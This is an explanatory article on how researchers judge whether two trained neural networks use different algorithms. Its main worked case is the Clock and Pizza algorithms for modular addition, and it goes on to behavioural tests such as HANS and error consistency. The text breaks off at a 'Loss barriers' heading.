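# How to judge whether two trained neural networks use different algorithms

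## What does it mean for two networks to use different algorithms?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Training adjusts its weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the weights, often for one network at a time. A second network trained on the same task may give the same answers by a different procedure.

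Two ordinary computer programs can compute the same function with different algorithms. For example, one program might check a list of numbers for duplicates by sorting it, so that 7, 3, 9, 3 becomes 3, 3, 7, 9, and then comparing each number with its neighbour. Another might go through the list once, counting how often each value has appeared and stopping when a count reaches two. Both programs give the same output for every list, so they compute the same function. Their algorithms differ because the first program produces a partly sorted list along the way, while the second produces a table of counts. An algorithm is the steps and intermediate quantities that lead from input to output, described independently of what carries them out. The implementation is the concrete thing that carries them out, so a laptop and a clerk with index cards can be different implementations of the same sorting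 algorithm.

The distinction is not always this clear. Two sorting programs may make their comparisons in different orders, and whether they use different algorithms depends on how finely one describes the steps. Formal theories of algorithm identity address this question.

Function, algorithm and implementation correspond to three levels, well known in neuroscience, that the British cognitive scientist David Marr (1945–1980) proposed for describing any system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply these levels to artificial networks and illustrate them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic (or representational) level, it adds using a particular notation and procedure. With decimal numerals, it starts from the least significant digits and carries, while binary or Roman numerals would need other steps.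 The implementation level describes the physical mechanism, such as gears or silicon. Because notation belongs to the algorithmic level, how a network represents a number is part of its algorithm. He and colleagues also ask that every study state the level of its main claim, since "this model completes sentences grammatically" and "this model finds the subject, then its number, then a matching verb" need different evidence.

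### The parts of a network

Modular addition is a task small enough to show all the parts. It means computing (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) used p = 59, so 40 and 30 give 11.

A network for this task first turns each input number into an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in that study) learned during training. The embeddings then pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's activation is the vector it produces for one input, and its representation is the set of those vectors over many inputs. The network finally outputs logits, one unnormalised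 score for each of the 59 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, also contain attention layers. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the input, and an attention layer gives each position a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. The network usually calculates the mixing weights from the vectors themselves, but an experimenter can hold them constant.

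A gradient lists how fast one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The same calculation can measure how sensitive a logit is to an embedding. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Changing only the seed produces a different trained network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) treats this as the smallest possible change between two models, and so as a bound on how much similarity to expect after larger changes.

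### Why different weights prove nothing

Networks trained from different seeds almost never have the same weights, but this is not evidence that they use different algorithms. A small example shows why. Consider a network with inputs a and b, hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a), and output 3h₁ + h₂. The output is a penalty of three for each unit by which a exceeds b, or one for each unit by which a falls short of b. The table compares this network with a copy whose hidden neurons are swapped and a copy in which one hidden neuron has doubled input weights and a halved output weight.

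| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Activation at a = 5, b = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | 3h₁ + h₂ | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Swapped | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(a − b) | h₁ + 3h₂ | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Rescaled | ReLU(2a − 2b) | ReLU(b − a) | 1.5h₁ + h₂ | (6, 0) | 9 |

The results agree for every other a and b too. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, provided each neuron keeps its own output weight. Rescaling doesn't change it either, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so doubling what goes into the neuron doubles what comes out, and the halved output weight cancels the change. (A neuron with a bias needs its bias doubled as well.) *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives both rules for a hidden layer of any width.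 A layer of d neurons has d! orderings and d free scaling factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 orderings, each with ten scaling factors that can take any positive value.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of other components. Neurons that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU lose the scaling symmetry, but flipping the signs of both a neuron's input and output weights still leaves the network's output unchanged. An attention layer scores pairs of positions by multiplying together two linear maps of their vectors, so a matching change to one map can cancel any invertible change to the other.

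Activations can also vary a good deal. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x for weight matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁, but changes the hidden activation from W₁x to QW₁x. The researchers used this freedom, and some more from parts of the input irrelevant to the task, to choose weights for a network that places items in a hierarchy. The network solved the task perfectly, and its hidden activations for the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

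Zhao and colleagues collect the theorems on whether these symmetries account for every way of computing the same function. For tanh networks, under known conditions, they do. Two such networks that agree on every possible input have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can compute the same function in ways these symmetries don't cover. For example, the neurons ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every x, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

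The tanh result implies that two tanh networks that agree on every conceivable input cannot use different algorithms, because their weights must match. Trained networks can use different algorithms because they only need to agree on the inputs of the task. Modular addition with p = 59, for example, has 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs. Two networks can answer all of them correctly and still respond differently to embedding vectors that don't represent any number. Their logits can also differ on the real inputs, as long as the correct answer has the highest logit. When researchers call two trained networks functionally the same, they generally mean that the networks give the same answers on the task's inputs.

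### An early attempt at comparison

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn largely the same features or radically different ones that perform equally well. (A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to.) This is close to how the question is posed today. The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the initial weights. The classifiers' accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%, so overall performance hardly distinguished them.

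They correlated the activity of every neuron in one network with that of every neuron in the same layer of another, then reordered the neurons to get the best match. Correlation ignores scale and the matching ignores order, so the method removes differences due to the two symmetries in the table above. Even so, 17% of neurons in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

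Two layers can carry the same information even when their neurons don't match one to one, so the 92% doesn't measure how much of the layer does something different. For example, one network might use six neurons to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a match. Li and colleagues therefore tried predicting each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept the number of contributors small. An average of 4.7 contributors gave a good trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of neurons represented similar information even where individual neurons did not match. In the deeper layers the prediction worked badly with or without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features really differed or the fitting had failed.

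### Two ways to be wrong

That leftover uncertainty is typical. An investigator can take two variants of one algorithm for two algorithms, or can take two algorithms for one.

If we compare networks in too much detail, we can mistake variants of one algorithm for different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives an example involving circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a given computation. An automatic search of a single language model, run under five conditions, returned circuits with different connections. But the connections found under only one condition look largely like accidents of the search. In three models of increasing size, 87% to 89% of them appeared in only one of three repeated runs, compared with 8% to 17% of the connections shared by all five conditions. The shared connections also moved towards the right answer, layer by layer, almost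 exactly as the full circuit did, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 across five models. The circuits therefore probably carry out the same computation, though two procedures could in principle approach an answer at the same pace by different steps.

A comparison that is too coarse leads to the opposite mistake. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that detects fur texture and a neuron that detects the bodies of dogs. Their activations will correlate strongly on ordinary photographs because dogs are furry, but should differ on a photograph of a fur coat on a hanger. A high correlation can reflect which features happen to occur together in the dataset, and so hide the difference an investigator wanted to find.

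Modular addition has become the standard case because researchers disagree about whether networks trained on it learn one algorithm or two. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues claimed that small transformers learn two algorithms for the task, the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues now argue that these networks all use the same one.

### Universality, and why the answer matters

That dispute involves a broader conjecture, the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks and called their own evidence anecdotal. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four image models with different designs, along with a few other recurring low-level features.

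Later evidence has been mixed, partly because the hypothesis can mean several things. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong form from a weak one. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each implements in somewhat arbitrary circuits. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and reported that all of them used the same scheme, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. However, several families of matrices usually work for a given group, and networks trained from different random seeds differed in which families they used and how many. For modular addition, the corresponding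 choice is how many times the numbers wind around a circle before they return to zero. Chughtai and colleagues count this as support for the weak form and against the strong one. Under a finer description of the algorithm that includes the choice of matrices, the networks would count as running different algorithms.

Larger models show a similar split. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two language models for computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but different layers handled those concepts and the circuits built up differently across layers. A comparison of only two models can't show whether data, design or seed caused these differences. More encouragingly, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms it examined tended to recur in models of different sizes, even when circuit size varied.

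Reverse-engineering even a small network takes a great deal of labour, so it matters whether an explanation of one network also applies to another. Chughtai and colleagues point out that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the large ones people use. If it fails, the effort should go into automated methods that work directly on the models of interest. Assuming transfer is dangerous in medicine, for example, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating circuits from a model trained on data about a disease as an account of the disease, unless the same circuits appear when the model is retrained from several random starting points. In the best case Olah and colleagues imagined, researchers would catalogue visual features once, as in a periodic table, and recognise them in every model. In the worst case, researchers would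 have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

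## How does the gradient-symmetry test tell two modular-addition algorithms apart?

The gradient-symmetry test compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to distinguish networks that multiply parts of their inputs together from networks that add the inputs first and process only the sum.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo p = 59. Model B has ordinary learned attention, while Model A has constant attention, so its attention layer passes on a plain sum of the two positions' vectors whatever the numbers are. In their main experiments, they trained each network on a random 80% of the input pairs and kept it only if it answered all the remaining pairs correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish the networks.

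### The Clock adds angles

Model B resembles a transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues had analyzed earlier in 2023, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used p = 113 and described the transformer's procedure as rotation around a circle. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Clock.

The Clock first places each number a on a circle by giving it the embedding E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. On an ordinary clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so neighbouring numbers are 30° apart.

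The next step adds the angles of a and b. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term on the right multiplies something computed from a by something computed from b. Attention can supply such products, because it multiplies each position's vector by a mixing weight that itself depends on the inputs. The last step compares the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer c, which gives the logit

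Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. With a single circle, the margin is tiny. For p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer's logit exceeds its neighbours' by 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.006. Networks widen the margin by adding the logits from several circles with different values of k, because the cosines all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

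Nanda and colleagues found five circles in their network, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five corresponding cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. To test this account, they altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss (the error that training minimises), while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with fitted formulas containing products of sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

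*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends this account to multiplication modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. The transformer in that study adds the exponents in the same circular way.

### The Pizza averages points

Constant attention can't provide the products that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A uses a different procedure, the Pizza, which starts from the same circular embeddings but takes the midpoint of the two points:

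(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The network only has to add and halve to get the left-hand side. The right-hand side gives the midpoint's position, which is on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the correct answer. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, although they may fall on either side of the centre. The region closest to that line consists of two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

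To find the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling also merges the two opposite slices, because angles 180° apart become 360° apart. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t (the gap never exceeds about 0.17). ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is approximately

Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

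This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is large when a and b are close together on the circle and small when they are nearly opposite. The table shows the calculation for four pairs on a clock face, using the logit of the correct answer.

| Pair | Answer | Clock: summed angle | Clock logit | Pizza: midpoint | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
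| 1, 3 | 4 | 30° + 90° = 120° | 1 | 0.87 from the centre, at 60° | 0.87 |
| 6, 10 | 4 | 180° + 300° = 480°, same as 120° | 1 | 0.50 from the centre, at 240° | 0.50 |
| 5, 11 | 4 | 150° + 330° = 480°, same as 120° | 1 | at the centre | 0 |
| 2, 8 | 10 | 60° + 240° = 300° | 1 | at the centre | 0 |

The number 4 sits at 120° on the clock face. Doubling 60° gives 120°, and doubling 240° gives 480°, which is also 120°, so the Pizza gets the top two pairs right. It fails on the others because 5 and 11 are antipodal (directly opposite each other), as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre. The correct answers are 4 and 10, but all twelve logits are zero in both cases, and nothing later in the network can recover the difference.

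No two numbers are exactly opposite each other when p is odd, but some pairs nearly are. With p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre. A circle with another value of k places different pairs nearly opposite each other, so combining several circles can give the right answer for most of the pairs that any one circle gets wrong.

### Gradient symmetricity

Both logit formulas stay the same when a and b are swapped, as they should for addition, so the test compares how fast the output changes with each input. The product xy of two ordinary numbers also stays the same when x and y are swapped, but it grows at the rate y when x increases and at the rate x when y increases. The sum x + y grows at the rate 1 in both cases. Unequal rates of change can therefore reveal a multiplication even when the output is symmetric.

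Gradient symmetricity applies this idea to embeddings. For a triple (a, b, c), one computes the gradient of the logit for c with respect to the embedding of a, and then with respect to the embedding of b. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gradient symmetricity is the average over a set S of triples:

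s = (1/|S|) · Σ sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples. They note that the Clock's two gradients generally differ, but they don't say what an ideal Clock would score. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, supplies the figure. Written in terms of the embeddings, the Clock's logit is

(cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb) · cos wc + (sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb) · sin wc.

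The gradient with respect to E_a is (cos(w(c − b)), sin(w(c − b))), a vector of length 1 at angle w(c − b). The gradient with respect to E_b also has length 1, at angle w(c − a). The angle between them is w(a − b), so their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)) for every answer c. It is 1 when a = b and −1 when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. Over all pairs, a − b modulo p takes every value from 0 to p − 1 equally often, so the cosines sum to zero. An ideal Clock therefore has a gradient symmetricity of 0. The same is true with several circles if they lie in perpendicular planes.

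An ideal Pizza algorithm scores 1 because its logit depends on the embeddings only through E_a + E_b. The same small change to either embedding changes that sum by the same amount, so the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are identical.

The measured gradient symmetry was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B. Model A is very close to the ideal Pizza, but Model B is some way from the ideal Clock. The random choice of 100 triples would typically shift an ideal one-circle Clock's score by about 7 percentage points, too little to explain Model B's 33%. Zhong and colleagues allow for hybrids, in which some circles follow the Clock and others the Pizza. A network with two Clock circles and one Pizza circle would score a third if all three contributed equally to the gradients. But we can't tell from an intermediate score where the extra symmetry comes from, and we can't assume that Model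 B is such a hybrid, because its individual circles, examined below, didn't show the Pizza's characteristic failures.

Model A's architecture also nearly guarantees its high score, so the score is less informative than it looks. Any function of E_a + E_b has identical gradients with respect to E_a and E_b. Constant attention passes that sum, after a linear map, to the later layers. The gradients can differ only because those layers also receive a copy of the second number's vector through the skip connection, a path that bypasses the attention layer. A score near 1 is more informative when the architecture allows a lower one. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained such a score, 0.995, from a transformer with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 instead of 128.

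### Distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues' other measure uses only the logits of correct answers. The Pizza's logit for the correct answer is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, because the other cosine equals 1 when c = a + b. This logit depends only on the difference between the inputs. The Clock's logit for the correct answer is always 1.

Distance irrelevance measures how much of the spread in these logits remains among pairs with the same difference. For each difference d from 0 to p − 1, one takes the standard deviation of the correct-answer logits over the pairs whose difference is d. The average of these p standard deviations, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs, is the distance irrelevance:

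q = [(1/p) · Σ_d std(correct logits with difference d)] / std(all correct logits)

Distance irrelevance ranges from 0 to 1. A network that perfectly implements the Pizza algorithm scores 0, because input pairs with the same difference all have the same correct-answer logit. Model A scored 0.17.

An ideal Clock's score is undefined (0/0), because its correct-answer logits are all equal and both standard deviations are therefore zero. Model B's score of 0.85 must therefore come from variation that the Clock formula leaves out. Since the variance within groups is at least the square of the average standard deviation, this score means that a − b accounts for at most about 28% (1 − 0.85²) of the variance in Model B's correct-answer logits. This is evidence against the Pizza but not specifically for the Clock, because random noise unrelated to a − b would also give a score close to 1.

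Zhong and colleagues report that distance irrelevance is typically 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks. They observed these ranges in the networks they trained and did not derive them from the formulas. To separate the two algorithms in a larger set of networks, they used cut-offs of 0.6 for distance irrelevance and 98% for gradient symmetricity.

### Isolating the circles

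Both measures reduce a network to a single score. To check what produced those scores, Zhong and colleagues also edited the networks' embeddings. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In both models the leading directions came in pairs, and the 59 numbers formed a circle when plotted along each pair. They then kept one or a few circles, deleted the rest of the embedding, and left the network's other weights unchanged, a method they call circle isolation.

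With one circle left, Model A answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers are too close to the centre. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4%, but a footnote and an appendix in the same paper give 99.7% for its three main circles, and the paper doesn't reconcile the figures. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy after isolation didn't depend on a − b.

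However, the isolated circles of Model B didn't behave exactly like ideal Clocks, because the logits of correct answers varied with a + b, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads off the answer imperfectly from only one circle. This would give inputs with the same sum the same logit error.

Isolating the circles also let them compare the two logit formulas directly. For each of Model A's three main circles, they calculated how much of the variance in all 59 × 59 × 59 = 205,379 logits each formula explained.

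| Circle in Model A | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so each predicts much of what the other does. The Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in perfect Pizza logits (a correlation of about 0.90), so the 75% doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock. The 80% and 0.90 are again calculated from the formulas and aren't results in the paper. The informative part of the table is how close the Pizza formula comes to 100%.

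### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

A formula can fit the logits even if the network doesn't take the proposed steps, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the weights of a network related to Model A. This network has no attention; it adds the embeddings and passes the sum through two ReLU layers. Each circle had its own set of hidden neurons, with little interference between circles. For one circle, they identified 44 neurons, fed them a point at the angle t, and combined their outputs using the network's weights. The result closely followed 8cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the original angle, which shows that the layer does perform the doubling, at least in that network.

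Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, objected that trying every possible input shows what a layer does without explaining how. They trained 151 constant-attention transformers with p = 59 and studied one closely. Each hidden neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, set by an angle φ. The neuron's output weights follow a wave over the possible answers, and that wave is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the contributions of many such neurons, with their angles spread around the circle, approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

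∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral takes the half angle w(a + b)/2 on the left and gives the full angle w(a + b) on the right. In the network studied closely, the sum over the actual neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Most, but not all, of the other networks showed the same pattern.

Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to all the logits of their main network, a constant-attention network of the kind that was supposed to use the Pizza. Unexpectedly, the Clock formula did better, with an R² (the proportion of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. To explain this, they split the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the contribution of the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza formula did better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock formula. The x/2 part adds a smaller contribution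 that evens out the Pizza's logits.

The correction comes from waves at twice the main frequency. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles of this kind in Model A and called them accompanying pizzas. Such a circle adds approximately

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits. When two numbers are antipodal, cos(w(a − b)) = −1, so the whole expression is positive for the correct answer just where the main Pizza gives zero. The pair 5 and 11 from the earlier table shows how this works. On a circle with doubled angles, 5 and 11 both sit at 300°, so their midpoint is there too, at full distance from the centre. The minus sign turns 300° into 120°, the position of the correct answer, 4. For 2 and 8 the doubled angle is 120°, which the minus sign turns into 300°, the position of 10.

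Yip and colleagues' result weakens one kind of evidence for the Clock. Their network can't use attention to multiply its inputs, yet its logits fit the Clock formula at least as well as those of Nanda and colleagues' network (98% against 95%, a small gap that means little because the networks differ in p and in training). A close fit to the Clock's logits therefore doesn't show that a network computed them by adding angles. It also doesn't imply a high distance irrelevance. That measure divides by the total spread of the correct-answer logits, however small, so even a weak dependence on a − b produces a low score if those logits don't otherwise vary.

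### What the measures can rule out

When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use high gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock, because multiplying the inputs makes the gradients unequal. They use low distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza, because they consider logits that depend on a − b highly suggestive of it. In their main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two measures agreed on most Pizza networks.

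The gradient-symmetry test and the distance measure would give conflicting results for a hypothetical network that averaged the two embeddings, as the Pizza does, but then stretched the midpoint onto the circle before doubling its angle. Except for antipodal pairs, its logits would be exactly those of the Clock, with no dependence on a − b. Its gradients with respect to the two embeddings would still be identical, because its output would depend only on their sum. The gradient test would correctly rule out the Clock, but the distance measure would give no reason to call the network a Pizza.

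The reverse inferences are weaker. A Clock should have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, but other networks can have them too. Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high. After circle isolation, its logits looked similar but not identical to a Clock's. Zhong and colleagues left the explanation for later work.

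Many networks also fall outside the comparison because their embeddings don't form circles. Some arrange the numbers along a line, and others along a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues screened these out with a separate score for how closely the four leading components of the embedding match pure waves, and required at least 99.5%. Across a range of settings between constant and learned attention, only 34.31% of their one-layer transformers passed, so the classification into Clock and Pizza leaves out the rest.

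The test is also limited by how Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza. They proved that any symmetric combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, using only addition and fixed weights, contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so they define the Pizza by this factor in the output rather than by a particular circuit. Networks can produce the factor in more than one way. For example, a network could take the absolute value of the dot product between the midpoint and a vector at half the angle of each answer. The steps and the logits for wrong answers would differ from those of the angle-doubling version they found, but in the ideal case both versions would have a gradient symmetricity of 1 and a distance irrelevance of 0, so the two measures can't separate them. Zhong and colleagues mention this variant and say that it isn't common in trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues and *Uncovering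 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) dispute that the measures separate two algorithms at all.

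## What can a network's behaviour reveal about its algorithm?

Unlike the gradient-symmetry test, which needs access to a network's internals, a behavioural test needs only inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it to closed systems and even to people. But if two networks give identical outputs on every possible input, no behavioural test can distinguish their algorithms. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort. They conclude that similar outputs are necessary for two systems to share a strategy (their word for an algorithm), but not sufficient.

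Two networks that use the same algorithm need not give exactly the same outputs, because they can follow the same steps with different learned numbers. For example, two networks that use the Clock algorithm for modular addition can use different circles and so give different logits for the same pair of inputs. A difference in outputs therefore shows that two networks compute different functions, but whether they also use different algorithms depends on the kind of difference.

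### Same training, different generalisation

Trained networks usually differ somewhere outside their training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for such differences in BERT, a transformer language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the trained model, training each one further to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence pairs came from a dataset called MNLI, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier varied between runs.

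The 100 networks behaved very similarly on new MNLI pairs. Their accuracies fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to detect the use of shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The table shows three kinds of pair on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, with the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 networks. Guessing would score 50%, because the task is only to decide whether the first sentence implies the second.

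| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% |

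The swapped pairs show how an unusual input can be evidence against a particular algorithm. An algorithm that ignores word order can't distinguish "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer", so it would accept that one follows from the other. A network that rejects most swapped sentences, but still accepts nearly all the sentences that do follow, is probably not using that algorithm. A score of 0%, where the network accepts every swapped sentence, is harder to interpret, because the network may discard word order or may represent it but give it too little weight.

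The spread in scores doesn't by itself show that the networks use different algorithms. Across all the sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. One algorithm that weighs word overlap against sentence structure could produce this range if the weighting differed between training runs. Since every network failed on passives, none had learned the general rule that HANS tests.

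### Errors on the same inputs

Two networks with equal accuracy may fail on different inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency to measure how far two systems fail on the same ones. It starts from c_obs, the share of inputs on which the systems are either both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share

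c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the inputs. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, measures how much two systems agree beyond chance. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of inputs. If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative κ means the systems tend to fail on different inputs.

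Geirhos and colleagues compared human observers with sixteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. They used altered photographs because both people and networks make too few errors on ordinary ones. In one set, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On this set, the average κ between pairs of people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, and 0.711 between the two networks. The highest κ in the study was 0.793, between an 18-layer and a 121-layer network on line drawings.

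From these results, Geirhos and colleagues inferred that people and networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks use fairly similar ones. But by their own principle, shared errors are not enough to establish that the networks share a strategy. McCoy and colleagues' figures show that such an inference could be badly wrong. Two BERTs with accuracies of 84% would agree on about 73% of MNLI pairs by chance, and they agreed on at least 93.1%, so their error consistency was at least 0.74 (a calculation that is in neither paper). This value is close to the highest among the image classifiers, yet some of the same BERTs rejected most swapped sentences and others rejected none.

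Low values of κ also need careful interpretation, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%. With those accuracies, one system must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of the images, which caps κ at about 0.56 even if the network misclassifies every image that the person does. κ also ignores which wrong answer a system gives, so two networks count as agreeing when one labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a car.

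Small differences in κ may be noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimated confidence intervals for κ by recalculating it on many random resamplings of the data (bootstrapping). It found that the gap between humans and machines is probably real, but that κ is too noisy to resolve differences between models. Geirhos and colleagues had pointed out that AlexNet, a network from 2012, was more consistent with people than CORnet-S was (0.080 against 0.066), but a gap that small now looks like weak evidence.

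Error consistency can't compare two networks that answer every modular addition pair correctly, because c_exp = 1 and κ is therefore 0/0. The only behaviour left to compare is their confidence, meaning how far the correct answer's logit is above the others and how this varies between inputs. Distance irrelevance tests this, but Yip and colleagues showed that different steps can produce much the same logits.

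### Loss barriers

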